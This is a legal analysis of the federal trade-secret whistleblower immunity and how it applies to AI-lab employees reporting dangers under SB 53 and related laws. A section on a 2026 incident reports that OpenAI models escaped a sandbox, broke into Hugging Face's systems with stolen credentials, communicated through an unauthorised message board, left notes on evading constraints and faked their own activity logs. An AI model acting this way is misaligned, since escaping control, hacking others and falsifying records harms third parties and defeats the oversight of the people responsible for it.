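Ruth's safest choice may be to leave the report where it is and tell the lawyer what it contains. The immunity covers that conversation if it meets the usual conditions, and the company has no copying to sue over, though it could still sue under the NDA. If she leaves it there, though, the report may disappear. Loftus's lawyer said his client had taken Unum's papers to prevent their destruction. Ruth's lawyer could write to the company and demand that it preserve the report, but the letter would reveal that somebody had told the lawyer about it.

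## What must employers tell workers about the immunity?

Under subsection (b)(3), an employer must give notice of the immunity in any agreement with an employee that governs the use of trade secrets or other confidential information. Without notice, workers may not know about the immunity when they decide whether to report something. The notice need not be prominent, and the employer can put it in a separate policy that the agreement refers to. Menell had proposed a stronger rule, that NDAs mention the immunity prominently, since an NDA is often what convinces people they have to keep quiet.

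Ruth's immunity does not depend on the notice. If her NDA never mentions section 1833(b), she is still immune for sending the test report to the attorney general. The omission only limits what the company could collect from her if it sued her and won.

### Which agreements need it

The duty to give notice extends well beyond documents called NDAs. *Employers, Beware* (2016), a warning the law firm Fisher Phillips published the day after the Act became law, lists separation agreements, pay agreements, agreements about using personal devices for work, and even job applications, if they contain contractual confidentiality terms. A contract that covers "other confidential information" requires the notice even if it never mentions trade secrets.

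The notice requirement covers only agreements made or updated after 11 May 2016. That date excludes few people at the newer AI developers, since OpenAI was five months old at the time and Anthropic did not exist. An engineer who joined Google in 2012 could still be working under an NDA without the notice, and Google would not have to give her the notice until it updated that agreement or asked her to sign another, such as a share grant with a confidentiality clause. Congress did not define "updated". Under the word's ordinary meaning, adding a pay rise to a contract that contains a secrecy clause would probably count, but an employer could argue that only a change to the secrecy clause itself does.

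An employee might sign an NDA with the notice when she joins and a separation agreement without it when she leaves. The law firm Fisher Phillips expects employees in this position to argue that the employer loses its extra remedies because of the second agreement. The statute's text favours the employer. The penalty applies if the employer broke the notice rule and is suing "an employee to whom notice was not provided", and this employee got notice in the NDA.

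The case is harder when the notice comes after the disclosure. Suppose Ruth's NDA lacks the notice, she discloses the report, and the company first mentions the immunity in the separation agreement it offers her a month later. The company has literally given her notice before suing. But she needed the information when she was deciding what to do with the report, so a judge who considers the rule's purpose should give the late notice little weight.

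### Contractors and outside testers

For this rule, an "employee" includes any individual who works for the employer as a contractor or consultant. If a freelance biologist signs a developer's NDA to test an AI model for dangerous knowledge, the NDA should include the notice.

*Did You Tell Them?*, a guide from the law firm Ward and Smith, concludes that an employer apparently need not notify an outside firm's staff. If a developer hires a testing company, the testing company must include the notice in its agreements with its own staff. The developer probably doesn't have to notify them unless they also sign an agreement with the developer as individuals.

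The gap could be expensive for a tester. If the developer sues her directly, it can argue that it never employed her, so its failure to notify her doesn't limit what it can recover. Michael Pircio was in roughly this position when FirstEnergy, his employer's client, joined the suit against him.

### What the wording should contain

The statute requires "notice of the immunity" and sets no length or form. Fisher Phillips notes that employees will argue for notice of its full extent, and that the provision is hard to paraphrase. Its advice to employers is to attach the statutory text. An employer that would rather write its own notice should cover both routes to immunity, the conditions on each, and the rule for retaliation suits. It can do that in a paragraph:

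> Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), you are not criminally or civilly liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an attorney or, directly or indirectly, to a federal, state or local official, if your sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. You are also not liable for disclosing a trade secret in a document you file under seal in a lawsuit or other proceeding. If you sue an employer for retaliating against you for reporting a suspected violation, you may give the secret to your attorney and use it in the case, as long as you file any document containing it under seal and otherwise disclose it only under a court order. The company will not treat any disclosure this law protects as a breach of this agreement.

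The last sentence of that sample is the most useful one to a worker, though the statute does not require it. In it, the company gives up the right to sue for breach of the NDA over a disclosure the immunity covers. Without it, a company could meet the notice requirement in full and still bring that claim.

Less deliberate wording can have a similar effect. Fisher Phillips offers a sample clause under which the worker may disclose trade secrets "without fear of prosecution or liability" if she follows section 1833. She could fairly argue that "liability" includes liability for breach of contract. Incorporating the immunity defeated Clearsulting's contract claim over protected conduct, so an employer's lawyer who knows this may prefer to copy the statute, which refers more narrowly to "trade secret law". A judge could still treat the copied text as incorporating the immunity. Attaching the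 statute may therefore be the safest option for the employer but not the best one for the employee.

A company whose staff might report something to the SEC needs broader language than the immunity notice, because Rule 21F-17 also protects reports that contain no trade secrets.

### Pointing to a policy instead

An employer can also comply by including in the agreement a cross-reference to its policy on reporting suspected legal violations, as long as it has given the employee that policy. Fisher Phillips recommends giving the employee a paper copy of the policy with the agreement, since Congress did not specify how or when the employee should get it.

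Congress also did not expressly require the policy to mention the immunity. Read literally, the rule would let an employer meet its duty to give notice of the immunity with a policy that tells staff to report suspected violations to their manager or a company hotline and never mentions officials, attorneys or trade secrets. A judge could avoid that result by reading the cross-reference as another way to deliver the same notice, which is how Ward and Smith describe it. Fisher Phillips advises employers to describe the immunity in the policy, but no court seems to have decided whether it must be there.

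Lawyers on both sides quickly saw that employers could use cross-referencing to make the notice less visible. *The Whistleblower Protections Of The Defend Trade Secrets Act* (Law Offices of Daniel J. Hurson, 2016), written by a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, predicted that companies would bury the notice in a 200-page employee handbook. It quotes an alert that the law firm Sutherland sent a week after the Act became law, telling employers that cross-referencing would usually preserve their remedies "while limiting publication" of the whistleblower protections. Sutherland also suggested adding a warning that anyone who misappropriates trade secrets may have to pay exemplary damages and legal fees, which might deter "frivolous whistleblowing".

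The warning is accurate, but an engineer who reads it alongside the immunity could easily conclude that going to a lawyer is the risky choice. If the SEC has jurisdiction over her employer, a warning designed to deter reports might also violate Rule 21F-17, since the SEC penalised KBR for wording alone.

### The penalty in numbers

An employer that doesn't give an employee the required notice cannot collect exemplary damages or attorney's fees from that employee under the DTSA. For example, if an engineer willfully and maliciously misappropriates a secret and the company proves a loss of $5 million, a company that gave notice can seek that amount, up to $10 million more in exemplary damages, and its attorney's fees. A company that didn't give notice can still recover the $5 million, but not the exemplary damages or fees.

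Judges sometimes award the maximum exemplary damages, which are double the compensation. In a dispute between two technology companies, a trial court ordered Tata Consultancy Services to pay $56 million in compensation and $112 million in exemplary damages, as Higginson (2025) recounts in an opinion for a federal appeals court. The notice rule did not affect that case because Tata was a rival company, not an employee.

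Congress set no fine for a missing notice, gave no agency the job of enforcing the rule, and gave workers no right to sue over it. The company can still get an injunction and ordinary damages, and it can add a state claim. The penalty bars only exemplary damages and legal fees "under subparagraph (C) or (D)" of the DTSA's remedies section. The uniform act that most states have adopted separately allows legal fees and exemplary damages of up to twice the loss for wilful and malicious misappropriation.

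| | DTSA claim, notice given | DTSA claim, no notice | State claim under the uniform act, no notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven loss | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Exemplary damages | Up to $10 million | None | Up to $10 million |
| Maximum before fees | $15 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| Employer's legal fees | Possible | None | Possible |

The company cannot collect the same loss twice, but it can bring its federal and state claims in one lawsuit and choose the better result. An employee could argue that the exception in section 1838 covers all of section 1833(b), including the notice rule, but that argument is weak because the notice rule specifies the two federal remedies it removes and does not mention state law. So in most states, a company that failed to give the notice can probably recover the same money under state law.

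The DTSA lets a judge order a company that brought a trade-secret claim in bad faith to pay the employee's legal fees, whether or not the company had given her notice of the immunity.

The penalty for omitting the notice, which limits the damages an employer can recover, mainly benefits employees who took secrets to a competitor and happened to have a badly drafted contract. An employee who meets every condition of the immunity owes no damages, so she doesn't need the limit. A whistleblower who misses a condition might be liable, but a judge would often doubt that she acted maliciously, which exemplary damages require.

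The penalty does make sense for a whistleblower who misunderstands the immunity. Suppose Ruth honestly believes she may send the report to a journalist because nobody told her who the permitted recipients are. She has no immunity, and the company will describe the leak as malicious. If the company omitted the notice, she at least avoids paying triple damages under the DTSA for a mistake that a proper notice might have prevented.

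### *Xoran Holdings v. Luick*

In the leading ruling on the penalty, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan held in September 2017 that Xoran could not recover exemplary damages or attorney's fees under the DTSA because it had not given notice of the immunity in its employment agreement or anywhere else. Bloomberg Law's *2017 Trade Secrets Litigation Round-Up* (2018) describes this as the only opinion that year on the Act's whistleblower provisions. Rowe's *Snapshot of Trade Secret Developments* (2019) mistakenly attributes the ruling to a federal court in Pennsylvania.

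Neither account describes David Luick, the former employee whom Xoran sued, as a whistleblower. The case therefore shows the penalty's usual effect, which is to reduce what an employer can recover from a defendant accused of ordinary misappropriation.

The reduction in what Xoran could recover mattered more in Michigan than it would have in most states. Michigan's version of the uniform act leaves out exemplary damages, so Xoran had no state claim that could replace them, although Michigan does allow legal fees for wilful and malicious misappropriation.

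Xoran sued in 2016, within eight months of the Act, so Luick may well have signed his employment agreement before 11 May. If he did, and the company never updated it, the notice rule did not apply to that agreement and Xoran should have kept its claim to the extra money.

Taylor and Stein still relied on *Xoran* alone when they advised companies on the notice rule in 2020. The shortage of rulings is not surprising, because a judge need not decide whether an employer gave notice until the employer asks for exemplary damages or fees, and most trade-secret cases settle long before anybody proves malice. The penalty may matter more in settlement talks, where a defendant's lawyer can point out that the worst outcome on the federal claim is $5 million, not $15 million.

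### Does the notice reach anybody?

Nobody appears to have measured how many employers give the notice, or how many workers know about the immunity. The available evidence comes mostly from lawyers and is mixed.

Some lawyers presented the notice as optional. The law firm WSGR wrote that the DTSA does not "technically require" it, so employers must choose between informing their staff and forgoing the extra remedies. This accurately describes what happens to an employer that ignores the rule, but it misreads the statute, because Congress wrote that an employer "shall provide" notice. Sutherland told employers the same thing as WSGR and pointed out that many employees could never pay a large judgment, though it still recommended giving the notice in some form.

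Many companies evidently decided to comply. In THL (2017), a legal magazine, a lawyer remarked that the chief effect of the whistleblower provisions seemed to be that lawyers could charge clients for revising documents, which suggests that clients were having them revised. Many of the executive employment contracts that public companies have filed with the SEC since 2016 also repeat the statute's immunity language almost word for word. This is decent evidence of what large companies with expensive lawyers tell their executives, but poor evidence of what a start-up tells a contractor who signs its two-page NDA.

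Sutherland's point about large judgments is weaker at the leading AI developers, where some senior researchers hold shares worth millions of dollars. A company that sues one of them could collect exemplary damages, so it has a reason to give the notice and preserve its right to them.

An employer can also comply without any worker learning about the immunity. A new employee typically signs the NDA with a stack of other forms, when she is least likely to be thinking about reporting her employer, and she may need the information three years later. California, where most of the leading US AI developers have their headquarters, handles its own whistleblower law better, because Labor Code section 1102.8 requires employers to display a notice of employees' rights at work. But that notice covers reporting violations of law and protection from retaliation, and Congress required no similar display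 for the trade-secret immunity.

An employer need not mention that the immunity gives no protection against dismissal, so a worker who relies on the notice alone, however carefully she reads it, may think her job is safe. Even a specialist, the Law Offices of Daniel J. Hurson, wrote that the Act would let whistleblowers give information to the government "without fear of retaliation or liability".

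### AI developers' notices

Separation agreements with confidentiality terms are among the documents that must include notice of the immunity. Employment contracts at AI developers are mostly private, so outsiders cannot easily check the notices in them. The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements shows why the wording matters, because departing staff had to decide whether to sign without much idea of which terms a court would enforce.

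In October 2024 OpenAI published its internal whistleblowing policy, the Raising Concerns Policy. Publication helps because staff can show the policy to a lawyer without disclosing anything confidential. But publication alone does not satisfy subsection (b)(3). The company must refer to the policy in its agreements and provide it to the employees who sign them, and on the better reading the policy must describe the immunity.

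An engineer at any developer can check her position in a few minutes, ideally before she has anything to report, by searching every agreement she has signed for "1833" or "Defend Trade Secrets Act" and opening any reporting policy the agreements mention. If she finds a promise not to treat protected disclosures as a breach, she should keep a copy somewhere she can reach after she leaves, provided the company lets her keep her own contract. If she finds nothing, she still has the immunity, and her lawyer has an argument for limiting what the company can collect. The law offices of Hurson planned to tell regulators, in clients' submissions, when an employer had left out the notice, as a sign of how seriously it takes compliance.

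## Does it cover an AI danger that breaks no law?

The immunity does not cover a report of danger alone. A person who discloses a trade secret outside a sealed court filing is immune only if her sole purpose is to report or investigate "a suspected violation of law". An employee who thinks her employer's model is dangerous but legal therefore has no immunity if she sends the test results to a regulator.

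The phrase "suspected violation of law" is broad, though, and since January 2026 California has imposed safety duties on the largest AI developers. An engineer worried about a danger may therefore find that her employer has also broken a law.

### Which laws count

Congress put no limit on the word "law" in this phrase. In ordinary usage it includes federal and state statutes, agency regulations and city ordinances, and civil as well as criminal law. Wendy Christian alleged that Lannett had discriminated against her, which is a civil wrong, and the court found her immune.

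Company policies and contracts are not laws. If a developer promises a government testing institute early access to its models and then breaks the promise, an engineer who reports this has probably reported only a breach of contract. To be covered, she would need something more, such as evidence that the company lied to the institute.

It is less clear whether negligence counts as a "violation of law". Judges made most negligence law, but it is still law, so a company that carelessly injures people has arguably violated it. But lawyers rarely call negligence a "violation", and a negligence claim normally requires an injury, so a dangerous model that has not yet hurt anybody would not normally support one.

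The statute's wording gives some support for including foreign law. The sentence that grants immunity also refers to "Federal or State trade secret law", so Congress limited the word "law" when it wanted to. The notes in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* also show that before 2016 the exemption applied only if an American government body had "lawful authority" over the violation, and that Congress dropped this condition. An engineer who told a US official about a suspected breach of the European Union's AI Act could rely on both points.

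Her employer would have a good argument that the immunity covers only reports of suspected violations of US law. In *Small v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a gun law about people "convicted in any court" did not cover convictions abroad, because Congress usually legislates with domestic matters in mind. Congress also expressly included "foreign law" in the Lacey Act, which bans trade in illegally taken wildlife. A judge could rule for either side, so the engineer should look for a US law that the same conduct breaks.

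### How strong the suspicion must be

Section 1833(b) contains no reasonableness test. Congress included one in 18 U.S.C. 1514A, the securities-fraud whistleblower statute, which protects an employee who "reasonably believes" that she is reporting a violation. The trade-secret immunity requires only a "suspected" violation, and a person can suspect one on thin evidence.

An employer might ask a judge to add a reasonableness test, arguing that otherwise anybody could take any secret out of the company by claiming to suspect a violation. This argument is weaker than it sounds because the secret can go only to an official or an attorney in confidence, so a mistaken report should do the company little harm.

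The suspicion still has to be genuine. Suppose Ruth writes to a colleague that a release is "completely legal and completely reckless", and sends the test report to a state agency the next day. The company would probably get that message in discovery, and it would be strong evidence that she was not reporting a suspected violation.

Whether the immunity protects Ruth is less clear if she is wrong about the law. She might believe, wrongly, that federal law requires government approval before a company releases a model that can help make weapons. Read literally, the immunity protects her, because she did suspect a violation. An employer could reply that a person can be mistaken about the facts but cannot suspect a violation of a law that does not exist. Ruth's argument seems slightly stronger, since the immunity is meant for people who are not lawyers, but no court appears to have decided the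 point.

The statute also does not say who must suspect the violation. In August 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it "may have violated State and federal law" (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). If an investigator from one of those offices asked an OpenAI engineer for documents, the engineer could reasonably claim to be helping investigate a suspected violation even if she thought the company had done nothing illegal.

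Legal advice can end an engineer's immunity for later disclosures. If Ruth suspects that a release is illegal and shows a lawyer the test report to find out, she is investigating a suspected violation. If the lawyer tells her that no law forbids the release and she believes him, she no longer suspects a violation. She remains immune for showing him the report, but she would probably not be immune for sending it to an agency afterwards.

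### Violations that have not happened yet

People who worry about AI usually want to prevent harm, so it matters whether a person can "suspect" a violation that has not happened yet. The statute does not settle this. The SEC's whistleblower rules cover a possible violation that "has occurred, is ongoing, or is about to occur", but section 1833(b) has no comparable wording.

An engineer who reports a planned violation has two reasonable arguments for immunity. First, a plan can already be illegal, because two people who agree to commit a federal crime are guilty of conspiracy once one of them takes a step towards it. Second, an agency would much rather hear about a fraud before it happens than after, so a judge who considers the provision's purpose should hesitate to make a whistleblower wait.

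These arguments work best when the company has decided to do something illegal on a known date, and are much weaker when the engineer fears an accident. If she thinks careless testing may one day let a model damage somebody's computers, she is predicting harm, and whether that harm will involve a violation of law depends on what people at the company know and intend when it happens.

### The gap

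The Institute for Law & AI gives an example of a danger that may break no law. Internal testing shows that a model, "with a little jailbreaking", is extremely effective at helping someone who wants to make bioweapons. (Jailbreaking means getting past a model's safeguards with clever prompts.) The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests wants to tell the government.

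The institute uses the example to criticise California's general whistleblower statute, which protects only reports of violations. Section 1833(b) has the same problem. The test results probably include trade secrets, the government is a permitted recipient, and the employee is willing to report in confidence, but she still fails the purpose condition if the release is lawful.

Since 1978, federal law has protected government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" as a category separate from violations of law. Section 1833(b) lacks that wording, which is the best evidence that Congress did not mean to cover dangers that break no law, although senators may not have thought about it. Nothing in the record of the amendment suggests that they considered a private company whose product could be both legal and catastrophic.

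### Duties that can supply a violation

The gap narrows when legislators impose new duties on developers, because an employee can then suspect her employer of violating them. The most important example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law mainly requires developers to publish how they handle "catastrophic risk" and to follow what they publish, and it does not prohibit releasing a dangerous model.

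The definition of catastrophic risk covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

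New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act's text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Its maximum fines are also higher, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Nobody can violate the Act before it takes effect, so an engineer who learns in December 2026 that her employer plans to ignore it has only a future violation to report.

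Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, says California's law inspired the New York and Illinois laws.

Older laws against deception also matter. They do not mention AI, but they apply to what AI companies tell customers, investors and the government.

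| Law | What it requires or forbids | What an engineer might suspect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, large developers | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | The company skipped a step it promised | In force |
| SB 53, large developers | Summarise catastrophic-risk assessments and results when releasing a model | The summary leaves out an alarming result | In force |
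| SB 53, all frontier developers | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | The company hid an incident | In force |
| SB 53, all frontier developers | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | A public safety claim contradicts the tests | In force |
| RAISE Act | Similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for incidents | The same failures, in New York | In force from 1 January 2027 |
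| Federal and state consumer-protection law | No unfair or deceptive business practices | An advertisement misstates a test result | In force |
| Federal securities law | No materially false statements in connection with buying or selling securities | Investors heard that a failed test was a pass | In force |
| False Claims Act | No knowingly false claims for government money | The company billed an agency for safety testing it never did | In force |

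The immunity does not require that the violation carry a penalty. Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can fine only large developers, up to $1 million per violation. But smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and may not make false statements about catastrophic risk. An engineer who reports such a statement by a smaller developer could meet the immunity's requirement of a suspected violation of law, even though the state could not fine the developer under SB 53.

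Under *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a false statement violates the False Claims Act only if it is material to the government's decision to pay. This demanding test makes such cases hard to win, but an employee who suspects fraud on the government can qualify for immunity even if the government wins nothing, because the immunity depends on whether she suspected a violation.

### A lawful release after alarming tests

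Suppose the company in the bioweapons example is a large developer in California. It publishes an honest summary of the test results and adds the safeguards its framework requires for release. The engineer thinks those safeguards are far too weak. She has probably seen no violation of SB 53, so she would not be immune if she sent the full test file to a state agency.

She should check what the company has published and said before she gives up. She can suspect a violation if the published summary omits the result, if the framework required stronger safeguards than the company used, or if an executive has publicly denied that the model can help with weapons. A developer may redact trade secrets from what it publishes, but it must describe the redactions and explain them as far as it can without defeating their purpose. In practice, SB 53 lets a large developer release a dangerous model only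 if it is reasonably open about the danger.

A smaller developer can lawfully reveal much less. Its transparency report must cover subjects such as intended uses and supported languages, but not the results of risk assessments. If the report doesn't mention bioweapons, the developer hasn't lied, and the immunity still doesn't cover employees who disclose trade secrets to report a danger that breaks no law.

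Models that a company keeps for its own staff raise a similar problem. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to others. A large developer must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. An engineer has a violation to report if she knows that the summary is false or that the company never sent it, but probably not if the company sent an honest summary of an alarming risk.

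Sometimes an older law helps where SB 53 does not. The Institute for Law & AI imagines a company whose model gives effective guidance on conventional explosives and that lies to the public about the test results. Based on an earlier draft of SB 53, the institute concluded that the bill would probably not protect an employee who reported this, because conventional explosives are outside the definition of catastrophic risk. But the lie might still violate consumer-protection law. If it did, section 1833(b) could protect her from a trade-secret claim even if SB 53 did not protect her from dismissal.

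### A developer that ignores its own framework

Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety policy had usually violated no law. A regulator might have treated the broken promise as deceptive, as the Federal Trade Commission has done when companies broke their privacy policies, but it would have had to show that the promise misled consumers. SB 53 now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so an engineer who knows that such a developer skipped a promised test can report a violation without working out whom the promise misled.

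Within weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation of this kind. It alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets" (*Fortune*, 2026). The group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model. California's attorney general's office told *Fortune* only that it was committed to enforcing state law.

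An outside group can work only from public documents, but an employee may know which safeguards the company actually used, and an investigator would need that kind of evidence. She can also report without first deciding who is right about an ambiguous framework, because an honest suspicion is enough.

This route's weakness is that the developer writes its own rules. It can replace a firm promise with a vague one, as long as it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models came near certain dangers. After such a change, conduct that the old framework would have forbidden may no longer be a violation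 that an engineer can report.

The date of the conduct therefore matters. If the company skipped a test in March and deleted the requirement in April, the March failure was still a violation. The law is less clear about the 30 days SB 53 allows for publishing a change. A company might change its framework internally, act on the new version at once and publish it three weeks later. An engineer could argue that the published version stayed binding until the company replaced it, and that the company was misleading the public in the meantime. The company would reply that SB 53 gave it 30 days. The engineer can reasonably suspect a violation, but her lawyer should send the agency both versions and the dates.

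### False safety statements to investors

This is the easiest of the four cases. Suppose a developer tells investors during a funding round that its model passed an outside test for dangerous capabilities, and an engineer has the report showing that it failed. Federal law forbids materially false statements in connection with the sale of securities, including by private companies. She can send the report to the SEC in confidence, and her purpose would be to report a suspected violation of law, as the immunity requires.

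More AI employees may soon face this situation, because a company that sells shares to the public has to describe its business and risks in detail. OpenAI had filed for an initial public offering by mid-June 2026 (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*).

The engineer needs a false or misleading statement to point to. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the main SEC rule against misleading investors, so a company does not break that rule just by never mentioning the test. Half-truths do count, and a company that boasts about the nine tests its model passed but leaves out the tenth could be in trouble. Opinions are harder to challenge. If an executive writes that "we believe our models are safe", the statement may be lawful unless he did not believe it or it was misleading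 because of facts he left out.

A company could also argue that the engineer's real purpose was to warn the government about the model, and that fraud was an excuse. The word "solely" gives that argument some force. She can answer that nobody can prove a safety claim false without showing the danger, because the same test report proves both. That answer is even stronger under SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, because the danger is part of the violation. She should still choose her pages carefully, since this explanation would not cover documents about dangers on which the company made no false statement.

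### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a closed environment whose only outside link was a service for fetching software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. According to KQED, they inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to their test, and broke into its systems with stolen credentials and other methods.

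*AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), dates the escape to 9 July and the break-in to 11 July, and puts the number of automated actions at about 17,000. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its own models were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

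An engineer at OpenAI who wanted to warn the authorities before the break-in would have been in a very different legal position from one who wanted to give them evidence afterwards.

#### Before the break-in

There were warning signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a message board that its agents had set up to communicate without permission. An internal team saw activity on it and disallowed internet access in late May. The attorneys general's letter, drawing on press reports, adds that agents had left notes explaining how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests.

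Suppose an engineer saw these signs in June and feared that the next test would end in a real attack. The obvious law to consider is the CFAA, the federal anti-hacking law. But nobody at OpenAI was planning a break-in, and a fear that somebody might cause one by accident is a poor example of a suspected violation.

She would have done better to rely on the duties in SB 53. A large developer's framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI's framework promised monitoring that the company was not doing, that failure was a violation, and she did not have to wait for harm to occur.

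The agents' conduct might also have been a "critical safety incident" that SB 53 requires developers to report. Three of the four types of incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit the deception, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Secret notes on how to escape constraints come fairly close to that description. An engineer who knew that the company had failed to report them within 15 days could suspect a violation, though the company might dispute that the increase in risk was material.

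Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, cites a Reuters report that tied OpenAI to an incident in May in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. If that report is right, an engineer who knew about the incident could also have reported harm that had already happened. Without that incident, and without a breach of SB 53, a warning in June would have reported only a danger.

#### After the break-in

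By August an engineer could have pointed to several suspected violations of law. The fifteen attorneys general cited consumer-protection and data-privacy law and demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and not punish anyone for protected whistleblowing. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, and California's attorney general opened an investigation. An engineer who gave relevant records to one of these offices in confidence, to help with its inquiry, would have had a strong claim to immunity.

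It is much less certain that OpenAI broke the federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm, writes that a human who did what the models did would have committed a crime, but that the question is harder for an autonomous agent. Cohen and colleagues point to a part of the CFAA that punishes people who recklessly cause damage. They argue that a company could be reckless if it runs a model built to exploit software when the model has its safeguards off and any route to the internet.

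That theory is difficult to apply here because the provision they rely on requires intentional access to the computer as well as recklessness about the damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), which they cite, the defendant wrote a program to spread through other people's computers, so he intended it to enter them. OpenAI's staff told the models to hack inside a sandbox and apparently did not intend them to enter Hugging Face's systems. No court has yet decided how to assess intent in such a case. That open question would make prosecution harder, but it is enough for a whistleblower, who only needs to suspect a violation.

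California officials read SB 53 narrowly. On 10 August a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local. KQED partly attributes this to an express exclusion for the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to the fourth type of incident, and only when the test was designed to elicit deception against the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

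The state may have lacked some of the relevant facts in early August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research after working at OpenAI's offices, came out on 26 August. According to Mission Local's summary, it found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. An engineer who knew about the faked logs could reasonably have suspected that OpenAI should have reported an incident, even after an official had publicly doubted it. The official's view does not bind a court, and he may not have known about the logs.

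The incident also showed how much SB 53 leaves out. OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, Ziosi and colleagues were still recommending that the state ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents. If legislators widen the duty to report, an engineer who sees an early sign of trouble will more often have reason to suspect a violation.

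### Betting on a broad reading

A determined lawyer can find a possible violation in many dangerous AI releases. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair" practices as well as deceptive ones, and a practice can be unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Some states also punish reckless endangerment, which in New York means recklessly creating a substantial risk of serious physical injury, even if nobody gets hurt. An engineer could argue that releasing a model that helps people make bioweapons fits that definition.

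The provision's purpose supports a generous reading. Troutman quotes its stated aim, that employers "cannot bully whistleblowers or other litigants by threatening them with a lawsuit". An engineer who is unsure whether a danger is illegal is one of the people a company could most easily bully. The absence of a reasonableness test also supports this reading.

The argument against coverage is that "violation of law" has to exclude something. If every serious danger is a suspected violation because some prosecutor might call it reckless, the phrase means no more than "danger", a word Congress chose not to use. Applying an endangerment law to a software release would also be new, and judges are usually reluctant to treat a company as a criminal when people misuse a product it sold legally.

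A judge could accept a strained theory of how the danger breaks a law if the engineer sincerely believed it, since the immunity covers reports of suspected violations. But she would be relying on the judge's sympathy where the law is least clear, and a ruling might take years. If the judge decides that she was reporting only a danger, she is liable for whatever loss the company can prove. Even with a sympathetic judge, a vague theory will make it harder for her to win a motion to dismiss.

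She can improve her odds by relying on the most specific law available. A letter reporting that the company's published summary omits the result of a named test, contrary to SB 53, is much safer than one reporting that the release endangers the public. If her only legal theory is a stretch, she should first ask a lawyer whether it is plausible, because the immunity is more likely to cover that question than to cover a report to an agency. The lawyer can write down the theory before she discloses anything else, which would at least be evidence that she suspected a violation at the time.

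A whistleblower whose lawyer finds no plausible violation may still be able to warn an official without revealing a trade secret. Saying that the model helps people culture pathogens, without sharing methods, prompts or documents, may not disclose one. She would then need no immunity from a trade-secret claim, but her NDA could still forbid the conversation, and an official may do little with a warning without evidence.

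## Do AI whistleblower laws and bills close the gap?

These laws and bills close part of the gap. Several state and federal laws protect the job of a person who reports a danger that breaks no law, and some also stop her employer from using an NDA to prevent the report. None of them removes trade secret liability for that report, and neither would the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the main Senate bill on the subject.

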